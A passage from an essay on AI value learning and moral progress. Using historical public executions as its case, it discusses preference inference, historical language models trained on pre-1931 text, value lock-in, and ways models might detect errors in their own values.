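The 900 supporters may have had different reasons. One magistrate might want fewer murders and believe that public hangings deter them, while another might value the display whatever its effects. Both would choose answer A every time. Evidence that public hangings do not deter anyone would give the first a reason to reconsider, but it would be irrelevant to the second.

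*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a preference label records which answer won but not which considerations decided it. The label therefore does not distinguish a moral value from a factual belief. The reward model attaches its score to the recommendation of public hanging, with no record of the belief about deterrence. Even if all 900 people cared only about preventing murder, the system could learn their factual mistake as a value. One test for a moral correction is whether a practice depended on a false factual claim, and nobody can apply that test to a list of choices alone.

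Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate a person's reward function, which represents what the person wants, from the person's "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and false belief. They prove that even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

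The proof is that, whatever a person wants, we can imagine a planner that would turn those wants into the behaviour we observe. The magistrates of Hamburg might have wanted exactly the executions they carried out, wanted nothing and acted mechanically, or hated executions and always chosen whatever they wanted least. All three explanations predict the same executions, so observing more of the magistrates' behaviour cannot show which is right.

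Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest. A sensible one is probably longer because it has to describe human biases in detail, though they argue this informally and do not prove it. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation also produces one that is about equally simple and has exactly the opposite values.

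They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which it cannot get from observation alone. People must already share such assumptions, because they often agree about one another's motives. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, compares the problem to choosing between two scientific theories that make identical predictions. That choice makes no practical difference, but choosing between accounts of someone's preferences can matter greatly, because a machine could not serve the magistrates' wants without determining whether they loved or hated executions.

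The two magistrates are an easier case than these extreme examples. If we assume that people usually choose what they think will get them what they want, we can use more data to tell the magistrates apart.

| Further data | Magistrate who wants fewer murders | Magistrate who values the display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A choice between public and private hangings that he thinks deter equally well | Has no reason to prefer public ones | Chooses public ones |
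| Good evidence that murders did not increase where hangings became private | Becomes more willing to hide them | Still wants a crowd |
| An offer of enough extra police to prevent more murders than hangings do | Accepts the police instead | Wants the hangings as well |

A few historical choices help to show whether people wanted executions in order to reduce murder or for some other reason. Hardy's support for private hangings fits someone who wants fewer murders, whereas the mob that killed Jesse Washington after a court had sentenced him to death evidently valued something else. Sarat and Vidmar's experiment in Amherst also helps to separate these motives.

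Developers could collect this kind of data by asking raters what they expect each option to cause and whether they would choose differently if those expectations were wrong. Written reasons would also help, though people sometimes give reasons to make a good impression, as members of Parliament did in 1868.

### The people whose judgements are missing

Nobody in the example asked the condemned, and even a random sample would have included very few of them. The London and Middlesex courts ordered 434 hangings in the ten years from 1784, when London had a little under a million people, so about five in every 100,000 residents were hanged in a typical year. If five supporters among 100,000 raters changed sides because they were about to hang, the score gap would fall by less than a thousandth. A method that counts each judgement equally gives almost no weight to the few people whom the practice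 affects most.

The surviving documents have a different bias, because most come from the elite. Ward quotes one exception, John Taylor, a highwayman hanged in Boston in 1788. He recalled that when a doctor came to the jail to bargain for his body, the thought of dissection put him "in a cold sweat" and made his knees knock. Far more often, other people described such fears. An 1806 traveller to the United States reported that enslaved people feared the mutilation of their bodies because they hoped to return to their own country after death. That may be accurate, but we have only the traveller's account of what they believed. The chaplain's count of condemned prisoners has the same weakness, since he chose the question and reported the answers.

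Models trained on historical text, such as those in the ProgressGym project, would inherit these gaps. Developers can give more weight to the few statements that survive from prisoners, but they cannot recover what nobody wrote down. They could prompt a model to write what a condemned man might have said, but its output would have to draw largely on what chaplains, journalists and officials wrote about such men.

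Present-day data has gaps too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a study by Santy and colleagues, which found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Developers can reduce that bias by recruiting other raters, but they cannot recruit animals or future generations, both of which Williams lists among those we may be wronging.

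### Building in the consensus

*Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (Kenward and Sinclair, 2021) argues that even if developers solved all these technical problems and built a system that represented a society's moral consensus exactly, the system would still be dangerous. People trust machines whose moral judgements match their own, so companies have an incentive to build in prevailing values. Users may then rely on the machine for moral decisions, much as some non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to decide a medical dilemma for them.

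Kenward and Sinclair think moral progress usually happens when a minority persuades the majority through argument, example and sometimes self-sacrifice. A person who consults a machine instead is harder for that minority to reach. The machine also makes it easier to feel that ordinary behaviour is good enough. They compare the likely result to English employment law, which still contains rules designed for masters and servants because later rules depend on them.

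Kenward and Sinclair see two problems with engineers giving machines better values than most people have. They argue that a system based on prevailing values has at least some democratic legitimacy, whereas one with more progressive values would depend on the judgement of a few engineers. They also expect people to resent moral criticism from a machine, since people often dislike those who seem morally superior and distrust outsiders, and a machine cannot win them over by making a personal sacrifice. The second point is speculative, because they knew of no research on how people react to moral advice from machines.

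They also acknowledge that they could not estimate the size of the risk, because few machines made moral decisions in 2021, and that progressive machines might sometimes help. Part of their concern has since become more realistic, because chatbots now make it easy for many people to ask a machine for moral advice. But a chatbot can also explain a minority's argument to someone who would never have met a member of that minority. Whether it slows moral change probably depends on whether it gives people such arguments or only a verdict.

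Pock and colleagues are much more optimistic about models that have learned only to predict text. They argue that such models already contain a society's moral concepts, along with the conflicts between them, and that training them to express approved values may be counterproductive. When a model makes a strange moral judgement, they suggest treating it as possible evidence of how people really think before correcting it. This is a useful warning against removing disagreement too early. But a model that contains the cases for and against public hanging still has to give some answer, and text prediction favours whatever usually came next in its training text. The model also cannot contain objections that nobody recorded.

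Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, also oppose copying human judgements, which reflect the limits of human attention and reasoning. They would rather build systems whose moral reasoning improves as their computing power grows. They distinguish moral breadth, which is how many of the affected people and interests a system considers, from moral depth, which is how far it traces the consequences. The parliamentary debate of 1868 lacked breadth because speakers largely ignored the prisoner's pain.

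A system with greater breadth would at least include the prisoner. But Kanwal and colleagues measure improvement against a fixed moral objective and do not argue for any particular one. If that objective gave no weight to a murderer's suffering, or counted it as a benefit, better reasoning would not correct the mistake. People would still have to supply the system with one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

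Developers can't solve the problem by siding with minorities either. The 100 opponents of public hanging may have been right, but a minority can also want to bring back an old cruelty. A system that gave extra weight to minority opinions would have favored the view of the Americans who supported livestreaming Nidal Hasan's execution.

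## What models trained on historical text show

A set of judgements about public hanging gives little indication of which objectors are right. For a past society, we at least know which objections later generations accepted. Researchers can train a model only on text written before a certain date, then check whether it finds moral errors that later readers recognise. Studies so far have covered parts of this test.

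### Moral change as a curve

The simplest method measures how close a society's word for a practice was to its words for right and wrong. A word embedding gives each word a position in a many-dimensional space, where words used in similar contexts lie close together. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used embeddings that other researchers had trained on a huge collection of English books, with one set for each decade from 1800 to 1999.

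They started from a modern dictionary of moral terms, which psychologists had sorted into virtues and vices. For each decade, they averaged the positions of the virtue words to find one centre and those of the vice words to find another. The probability that any other word is morally positive then depends on its distances from the two centres, d₊ and d₋:

P(positive) = e^(−d₊) / (e^(−d₊) + e^(−d₋))

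A word equally far from both has a probability of 50 percent. To check the method, the researchers hid each dictionary word in turn and had the model classify it. With text from the 1990s, the model classified 90 percent of the words correctly. Its scores agreed less well (a correlation of 0.43) with people's ratings of how pleasant about 12,300 words are.

In the resulting curves, "slavery" began the nineteenth century on the border between virtue and vice and gradually moved into vice, with a drop around the 1860s. That was the time of the American Civil War, when an army was already ending slavery by force, so anyone in 1800 would have had little warning from the curve. The starting position is also ambiguous, because books by abolitionists and slaveholders could average out to the same place as books by people with no opinion.

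Xie and colleagues also searched 10,000 common nouns for the largest changes. Their finding that "propaganda" fell furthest towards vice is plausible, but the ten largest falls also included "seriousness" and "cheerfulness", which is hard to believe. "Jew" was among the words that became most moralised, and the model placed it closest to degradation. That result reflects prejudice in the books, but the method does not mark it as an error.

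In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) measured concern for others from the 1830s to the 1990s. They chose 84 words for relatives, allies, outsiders, animals and places. For each word, they took its average similarity to words such as "compassion" and subtracted its average similarity to words such as "apathy". The association with concern grew over time, which they interpret as support for the idea of moral progress.

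Their introduction gives wrongdoers as an example of those who receive the least moral concern, but their list has no word for criminals or prisoners. The closest are "vagrant", "beggar" and "pauper". So their result, like the study of language at the Old Bailey, provides little evidence of how people felt towards the condemned. The method would also be hard to apply to public execution itself, because "hang" and "execute" have other meanings, as in hanging a picture or executing a will.

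### Models that have not read the future

Researchers train historical language models on text from a past period to represent that period. Unlike a curve, which gives only one number per decade, such a model can at least produce an argument.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested whether a modern model could imitate the prose of an earlier period, which would take less work than training a new model on historical text. GPT-4o was prompted to continue passages from books of 1905–14. An automatic dating program placed most of the results in the twenty-first century, even when the prompt contained twenty examples of the period's prose. Further training worked better. After a smaller version of the model had trained on about two thousand passages from the period, the program dated its prose much as it dated genuine text. Expert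 readers judged versions trained on about two hundred passages, and they could still tell the difference. Asked to pick the one genuine passage out of four, they chose it 56 percent of the time and the retrained model's version 30 percent.

Newer models imitate the style much better. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chronologic* that GPT-6's imitations usually come within four years of the requested date. But the model exaggerates whatever now seems strange about the past, so characters say "thee" and "thou" too often and women are too pious. A modern model playing a member of Parliament in 1868 might exaggerate his cruelty in the same way, and its answers would then be evidence of how we imagine Victorians.

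The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained this way on English books, newspapers, patents and court cases from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on text published between 1700 and 1913. Books in Harvard's library make up 98 percent of that text, while the debates in Hansard and the trials at the Old Bailey together make up less than half of one percent. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a series of Polish models, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese.

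| Model | Language | Intended cutoff | Parameters | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | English | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | Polish | 1918 | 349 million | 3.1 billion words |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters |

The date cutoffs are hard to enforce. Liu first dated Chinese books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This method confused the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, with the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The repaired version still contains some later material, but its text comes mostly from before Britain had its own courts in China. It might therefore help test Bourgon's argument that the abolition of slicing had Chinese roots, though historians can also read the old arguments themselves.

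Text from after the cutoff date also leaked into the English models' training data. talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and can give some information about the United Nations. TypewriterLM generated a description of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that description to a journal that a library had catalogued under the year the series began.

Leaked values are much harder to find than leaked facts, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because someone has to elicit particular answers and judge them. Leaked facts are easy to recognise because nobody in 1913 could have known them. If TypewriterLM condemned a punishment that most people accepted in 1913, the objection might come from the text of the period, from a later book included by mistake, or from the model combining older ideas.

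Training a model to converse can also give it modern values. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they then used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They say that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. An earlier version wrote in modern-style lists after the grading stage. A humane remark from the chat version of talkie could therefore be partly due to Claude's influence.

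TypewriterLM's developers were stricter. They accepted a training answer only if its words came from a source passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". Fifteen of the practice dialogues came from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864. The strict rule made the model less capable. When asked about historical events from before its cutoff, the better chat version gave the right year and some correct information only 6 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for talkie on the same kind of question.

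### The prejudices of the period

Kocur reports that, given the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized Polish model continued with a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model wrote in the tone of a demographer, with invented figures that compared 700,000 foreign Jews with 82,000 in the whole province.

That opening invites prejudice, so Kocur also gave the largest model neutral openings. Of its 2,577 continuations, 320 (about 12 percent) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If the rest of the 320 were similar, a little over 1 percent of all the continuations would be prejudiced, but three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

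Kocur also had five present-day language models judge an earlier batch of 301 continuations by the same written criterion. The highest share that any model called prejudiced was 6.3 times the lowest. Modern developers know about antisemitism and try to train against this error, but their models still disagreed widely about which sentences expressed it. Anyone using a modern model to grade a historical one should expect this problem.

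These results fit what we would expect from text prediction. They don't show that a historical model can't criticise its period, because a model doesn't need to do that when it is only continuing newspaper columns.

### Conversations with a 1930 model

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, studied how talking to a historical model affects people today. They randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to chat with either talkie, the historical model, or GPT-5.5, a modern one. Participants also guessed how their model would complete sentences about disputed practices, such as spanking children or interracial marriage, and learned after each guess how close they were.

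Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much people valued it a hundred years ago. Most people believe morals have declined, though surveys give little support for this. The table shows the average rating for today minus the average for a century ago.

| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | −0.80 | +0.07 |
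| GPT-5.5 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

The people who had encountered talkie no longer thought morals had declined. Their opinion of the present did not change significantly, but their rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66. The drop may be a fair correction or an overreaction. The researchers had deliberately chosen contested practices, and the two models gave opposite judgments on ten of the twelve. Someone who has just read talkie's view of interracial marriage may think worse of people in 1930 in general, including how honest they were.

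Yakura and colleagues also point out that the models differ in style and ability as well as period, that participants knew which kind of model they were using, and that the second rating came only minutes after the conversation. So the experiment measures the effect of the whole encounter and does not show how long that effect lasts.

People in the talkie group were more likely to say they now saw the past and present differently, but not significantly more likely to have reconsidered their own values. Some participants did draw the lesson Williams would want. One wrote, "It made me wonder what we believe now that future generations will find shocking."

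Participants often asked talkie about women, race and homosexuality, and some pointed out that it supported equality in general but not for particular groups. These participants were applying the test for conflict with accepted principles, though nobody had told them to. But participants were asking about the subjects on which opinion has changed most since 1930, and a person in 1930 would not have known which subjects those would be.

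One of the twelve practices was the death penalty for murder. talkie's defense of it was that murder is so terrible that it "cannot be too severely punished". Taken literally, this would allow the state to do anything to a murderer, including breaking him on the wheel. Beccaria had argued for limits on punishment in 1764, and American and British law had long imposed them by 1930. But the quotation is weak evidence of what people believed in that period. The researchers picked it from 26 samples as a clear example of talkie's usual verdict, and the people who first wrote the model's stock phrases probably never meant many of them literally. talkie's verdicts matched the majority view on only five of the eight practices for which the researchers had old Gallup polls.

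### Fitting the period and criticising it

*Chronologic* systematically tests whether a model represents a period well. Underwood and colleagues wrote 866 questions from 187 texts dating from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a viewpoint as well as a date. One question is how an Indian nationalist historian of 1922 would describe the origins of Western education in India. The real answer credits Indians, while one of the wrong answers, taken from a colonial commission, credits a British official.

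The results depend on the scoring method. When models were scored on the probability they assigned to the genuine answers, talkie came first among those that could be tested this way. When models had to write their own answers, large modern systems did far better. GPT-6 scored 93 on filling in missing text, while the chat version of talkie scored 6. On longer writing, the best score was 72, on a scale where a typical genuine passage scores 90.

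The attention to viewpoint is useful because studying moral error requires keeping the people who object to a practice distinct from the majority. GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points when the researchers gave it the wrong viewpoint for each question, so the model was using the viewpoint it was given. Someone could in principle ask for a condemned prisoner's opinion of hanging, but the genuine answers come from published writing, which Underwood and colleagues warn mostly reflects the experience of the elite.

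The benchmark rewards answers that fit the period, and moral criticism often does not fit. Suppose it included a question about how a member of Parliament would defend the 1868 Act. An answer about rowdy crowds would score well, but one about slow strangulation would probably lose marks, since Neate was almost alone in pressing for a less painful method. A model needs to pass this kind of test before its criticism of a period is worth considering, but a model with a perfect score could still share all of the period's errors.

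### A test of period punishments

None of these projects tested whether a historical model produces criticism of the punishments used in the period its training text comes from. The closest is talkie's output on the death penalty, but this is a poor test because people still disagree about the death penalty. A better test would use the pain of hanging in the 1860s. People knew about it then but hardly discussed it, and within twenty years they took it seriously.

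Researchers could train a model on English text up to 1867. A much earlier cutoff would be difficult, since most of TypewriterLM's text dates from the nineteenth century. The researchers would tell the model how executioners hanged people, including that a prisoner might strangle slowly, and ask it for the considerations on each side. The score would depend on whether its answer included the prisoner's pain as a reason for change, not on its verdict about the death penalty.

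Researchers should ask the same questions about many other practices. Some should be harmless things that respectable Victorians disliked, such as fairs where poor people drank and sang, and others should be customs that nobody later regretted. Otherwise the researchers' own hindsight would identify the error, as it did for the people who questioned talkie about race. The comparison would also show whether the model objects to everything, in which case its objections wouldn't be evidence that it had found an error.

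It would also help to train a second model without Beccaria, Neate's proposal, Dickens's letters and any similar criticism the researchers could find. If the prisoner's pain appeared as an objection only in the first model's answers, that model was probably repeating an objection someone had already made. Finding it would still be useful, because rare objections are easily lost.

The models would also need to be tested on an easier task of the same form, such as deciding whether a toll breaks a road company's stated rules. Models this small may fail to notice a conflict between a rule and a practice even when nothing moral is involved.

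| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Only the model that read the critics mentions the pain | It found a rare objection in its text |
| Both models mention it | They derived it from more general principles, or some critics or later text remained |
| They object just as much to fairs | They criticise whatever the question draws attention to |
| They miss the pain and fail the toll task | They are too weak for the test |
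| They miss the pain but pass the toll task | They have probably learned the period's blind spot |

Kocur's automatic judges disagreed so much that human judges should mark the results, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Even then, the second row would be hard to interpret, because no filter removes every trace of an idea.

### Predicting the next century's values

With *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted AI systems to learn how morality changes, and they list the end of inhumane punishments among their examples of moral progress. They worry about value lock-in, in which present values, including mistaken ones, become so entrenched that later revision is unlikely. They argue that an AI system that learns today's values and repeats them to millions of people could preserve mistakes that a society would otherwise have corrected.

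They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, most of it in English, and made two models for each of nine centuries, 18 in all. Each model answers 5,104 questions about moral choices and opinions. The answers become a list of 19 numbers, and the similarity between two lists measures how close two models' values are. The century models stand in for the people of their time in three tasks:

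- In the first, an AI system receives each century's preferences in turn and must keep up with them.
- In the second, it receives the same preferences but must come close to the values of later centuries.
- In the third, the stand-in for humanity also learns from the AI system's answers, and the score measures how close it comes to later values.

One way to do the second task is to extrapolate from past changes. This method chooses the next value so that taking the differences between successive values M times gives zero. In the printed formula, M = 1 repeats the last value, and M = 2 continues a straight line, making the next value twice the last one minus the one before. Elsewhere, the paper describes M as the degree of the curve, which would make a straight line M = 1.

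Amsterdam had 151 executions in the second half of the seventeenth century and 281 in the next fifty years. A straight line through those figures predicts 2 × 281 − 151 = 411 for the fifty years after that. The same calculation predicts 68 breakings on the wheel, up from 36. We can check this kind of forecast for Chester, where executions rose from about nine a year in the 1580s to nearly seventeen in the 1620s. A straight line gives about 33 a year for the first decade of the eighteenth century, when the actual figure was one.

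These are counts of executions, whereas Qiu and colleagues extrapolate preferences. For each pair of answers, the model representing a century gives +1 if it ranks the first higher and −1 if it ranks the second higher. Suppose the first answer recommends public hanging. If the models for two consecutive centuries both rank it higher, the straight-line forecast is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same preference again. If the second century's model ranks it lower, the forecast is 2 × (−1) − 1 = −3, a stronger preference against it. The rule can exaggerate a change that has already started but can't predict a new one, so an error that everyone shares in both centuries remains in the forecast.

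Qiu and colleagues compared forecasting with retraining the system on each new century's preferences. They used RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Where they ran two variants, the table gives the better score. Higher scores are better, but scores for different tasks are not comparable.

| Method | Keeping up: RLHF | Keeping up: DPO | Later values: RLHF | Later values: DPO | Two-way influence: RLHF | Two-way influence: DPO |
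| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining each century | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| Forecast with M = 1 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | Failed | 36.5 |
| Forecast with M = 2 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | Failed | 39.0 |

Forecasting helped with RLHF, but the system that best matched later values made no forecast. The choice between RLHF and DPO often mattered more than the method being tested. In two cases, training left the model unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. They also acknowledge that their century models seem to reflect historical changes in values only to a limited extent, which makes those models an unreliable standard for scoring the systems.

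A deeper problem is that the scoring rewards closeness to later values, whatever those values are, so it cannot distinguish a correction from drift, even with better models. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but their score gives higher marks to values closer to the later century's. A system trained on Iranian text up to 1978 would score very well if it predicted the street hangings of the 1980s, as would a system in Amsterdam in 1700 that predicted more use of the breaking wheel.

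Another difficulty is that Qiu and colleagues made the century models by further training Llama 3, a modern model, on old text. Llama 3's original training data already covered the end of slavery and of public execution. If its thirteenth-century version moves easily towards modern values, that may be because it learned them in its original training. The expert readers could still tell a retrained model's imitations from genuine passages, which gives some reason to expect traces of modern text to remain. Models like talkie would be a cleaner starting point, but too little text survives to train one for the thirteenth century.

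### Testing for lock-in

The third task in *ProgressGym* is a small simulation of lock-in. In each round, the AI system learns from the preferences of a human stand-in. The stand-in then moves towards the next century's values while also learning from the system's answers. A system that only repeated old values would probably hold the stand-in back. The scores range from 36.5 to 39.0, but the results include no run without an AI system, so they cannot show whether any system slowed the stand-in.

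In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and other collaborators looked for the same feedback among real users. They argued that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write next. Besides running simulations, they studied logs of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The diversity of the conversations fell suddenly after OpenAI released new versions and stayed lower, as their hypothesis predicts. But the new versions could also have attracted different users with different tasks, and a drop in diversity doesn't show that anyone's moral opinions have become fixed.

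The experiment with talkie suggests another way to study lock-in, because it compared people who talked with a model whose values were familiar to people who talked with one whose values were strange. Participants who talked with GPT-5.5 described it as predictable and broadly in agreement with them, and their view of moral decline hardly changed. But the experiment measured only one belief, after one conversation of a few minutes. A study of lock-in would need to follow people who consult a model with familiar values for months, and test whether they become harder to persuade with good arguments against practices they accept.

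## Ways for present-day models to look for errors in their own values

Researchers can test a historical model for moral errors that later generations recognised. No later generation has yet judged the values of present-day models, so anyone looking for errors in those values needs a procedure that relies on what people already know. At least five procedures could serve, and some of them apply the philosophers' tests for a moral correction.

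| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the facts | A verdict and the reasons for it | Claims that are false or that nobody has checked |
| Look for contradictions | General principles and verdicts on particular cases | Pairs that cannot both be right |
| Ask those affected | Accounts by the people who bear the cost | Objections that the majority left out |
| Keep minority judgements | Every judgement, with who made it and why | Dissent and its reasons, instead of an average |
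| Allow for uncertainty | Rival moral views, with a probability and a stake for each | The option that does best across all of them |

England in 1820 is a good test case for these methods. On 1 May, executioners outside Newgate prison hanged five men who had plotted to murder the cabinet, and a masked man then cut off their heads in front of the crowd. Courts could still sentence people to death for many kinds of theft, and the Murder Act was still in force. Beccaria's book was more than fifty years old, so objections were in print, but most people accepted public hanging. In this thought experiment, a model has the abilities of today's best systems but is trained only on what English people had written by then.

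### Checking the facts

The model gives its verdict and its reasons, lists the factual claims behind each reason, and looks for evidence on each claim. Then it considers whether it would still reach the same verdict if a claim were false.

In 1820, the main argument for public hanging was that seeing it deterred crime. The model would have found many officials who said so and nobody who had measured it. It could not have called the claim false, but it could have reported that the practice was justified by an untested claim. It would have found even less evidence that beheading a man after hanging him deterred more crime.

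This procedure fails when the evidence is as biased as the verdict. A few years later, the chaplain's count of condemned prisoners would have looked like solid data. The procedure also has no effect on someone who values the spectacle for its own sake.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes a test of some of the skills a model needs to find errors in its own values. The model must pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, say how much each matters and why, reach a verdict, and identify any further information it should look for. The last step matters most here, because a model that never asks for evidence will not notice when evidence is missing.

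Models seem able to identify more moral considerations than their ordinary answers include. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) tested three leading models on dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. The models' ordinary answers scored between 68 and 72 percent against those lists. When the models had to write such lists themselves, they captured 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points and added many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

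It therefore makes sense to ask a model to list every relevant consideration before asking for its verdict. In 1820 such a list might have included the prisoner's pain, even though it rarely appeared in print. But Zhu and Lazar's scores probably overstate how well models do this. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, scored 86 percent on the list task and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that a long list of general points can earn a high score. The answer key also contains only considerations that philosophers have already thought of.

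### Looking for contradictions

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves. They told each of three models to reason as a follower of a particular ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and asked it three versions of a question about the same situation. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into a formal logic for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. When the researchers compared the answers in pairs, the share of pairs that were contradictory ranged from almost none to 78 percent, depending on the theory and the situation.

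All three models were small. The versions of each question differed slightly in the moral tension they raised, so some of the different answers may have been reasonable. The translation into logic could also have introduced mistakes. The method is still useful because it produces a specific pair of statements that a person can check.

A search for conflicts between values in England in 1820 would have found several. The English Bill of Rights prohibited cruel and unusual punishments, yet the executioner held up severed heads. Clergymen offered murderers God's forgiveness, while the courts denied them a grave. Jurors swore to give a true verdict, then valued stolen goods at thirty-nine shillings to save the thief from hanging. This last conflict would have pointed to the death penalty for theft, which Parliament largely abolished over the next twenty years, but none of the conflicts shows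 that it was wrong to hang a murderer in public.

A contradiction also doesn't show which side to give up. The Murder Act made English law more consistent and more cruel by adding dissection to the punishment for murder, so that murderers were punished more than thieves. Similarly, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites research in which training a model to be consistent reinforced its existing bad tendencies.

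Philosophers' usual answer is reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles, verdicts and background theories until they fit together. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares this to training in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its answers using written principles. The comparison is fair, but it extends to the method's main weakness, which is that someone with mistaken values, such as the sincere retributivist magistrate in Hamburg, could have reached a perfectly stable equilibrium.

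Developers can also compare models with one another. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 situations that force a choice between two values. Where the models disagreed most, they broke their developers' written rules 5 to 13 times as often. Disagreement is therefore an easily measured sign that the rules conflict or leave something out, but it can't reveal an error that every model shares. Twelve models trained on English writing from before 1820 might have disagreed about hanging forgers while all approving of hanging murderers in public.

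### Listening to the people affected and to dissenters

To use testimony, a model has to work out who suffers from a practice and then find what those people said about it. A model in 1820 could have found William Smith's plea for a grave and relatives' petitions for bodies. These would have drawn its attention to what the law did to corpses, but they contain much less about the crowd.

The obvious weakness of relying on prisoners' testimony is that few prisoners left any. A present-day model could tell its user that it has not heard from the people affected and suggest whom to ask, instead of inventing testimony.

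Some of those affected by a model's values can never be asked for their views. *MORU*, a set of 201 test questions, measures a model's compassion towards aliens, digital minds and vulnerable humans. In 32 of them, the model plays a researcher who has found living things in the ocean of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. The test can show whether a model considers such beings, but not how much they really matter.

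Another procedure is to keep minority judgements. A model in 1820 would report that most writers accepted public hanging and a few objected, and give the objectors' reasons, instead of saying that public hanging is right. This prevents developers from averaging the objections away or deleting them as labelling mistakes. But it also keeps every other minority view, including the one in an anonymous English pamphlet of 1701, which argued that hanging was too mild for murderers and robbers and recommended breaking some of them on the wheel. The model would need one of the other procedures to choose between these views.

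Current tests of moral reasoning tend to penalise dissent. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that they mainly check whether a model reproduces the distribution of human values. For example, in *MM-MoralBench*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed models pictures of everyday wrongs and counted an answer as correct if it matched human moral standards. They found that the models gave more weight to care and fairness, and less to sanctity, than most people do.

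They treat this as a defect, and it may be one. But a model in 1820 that gave more weight to a prisoner's suffering than to respect for authority would have scored lower in the same way, even though it was detecting something most people had missed.

Some of the disagreement may survive inside a model even if its answers don't show it. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found separate internal patterns for concerns such as care, loyalty and authority in 14 models. The patterns came from the original training on text, and later training changed only some of them. Artificially strengthening a pattern shifted the model's moral judgements in a predictable direction. Developers could use this to find out which verdicts depend on a single concern, though they would still have to decide whether that concern deserved so much weight.

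### Acting under moral uncertainty

A model that is unsure which moral view is right can compare what is at stake on each. Suppose p is the chance that the objectors to a practice are right, L is the harm the practice does if they are, and G is the benefit of keeping it if they are wrong. Giving up the practice is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

The table applies this to England in 1820. All the numbers are invented, and p is 10 percent throughout.

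| Practice | L | G | p × L | (1 − p) × G | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beheading the corpse | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | Give it up |
| Killing in public | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Give it up, narrowly |
| The death penalty for murder | 50 | 10 | 5 | 9 | Keep it |

The method is good at finding practices that have little benefit even if their defenders are right. It would have recommended ending the beheading of corpses even without proof that the practice was wrong. It is less reliable in closer cases, such as public killing, where the result would reverse if p were 9 percent instead of 10. A model that learned its probabilities from English books would probably have put p far too low, because people who accepted the practice wrote most of those books.

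The stakes are just as hard to set. The degradation of a prisoner and the prevention of a burglary have no obvious common unit. A very unlikely view can also dominate the calculation if the stakes under it are high enough. Some Christians had taught that a country that spared murderers shared their guilt before God. Even a 1 percent chance of divine punishment for a whole nation could outweigh everything else in the table.

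### Asking a model for taboos

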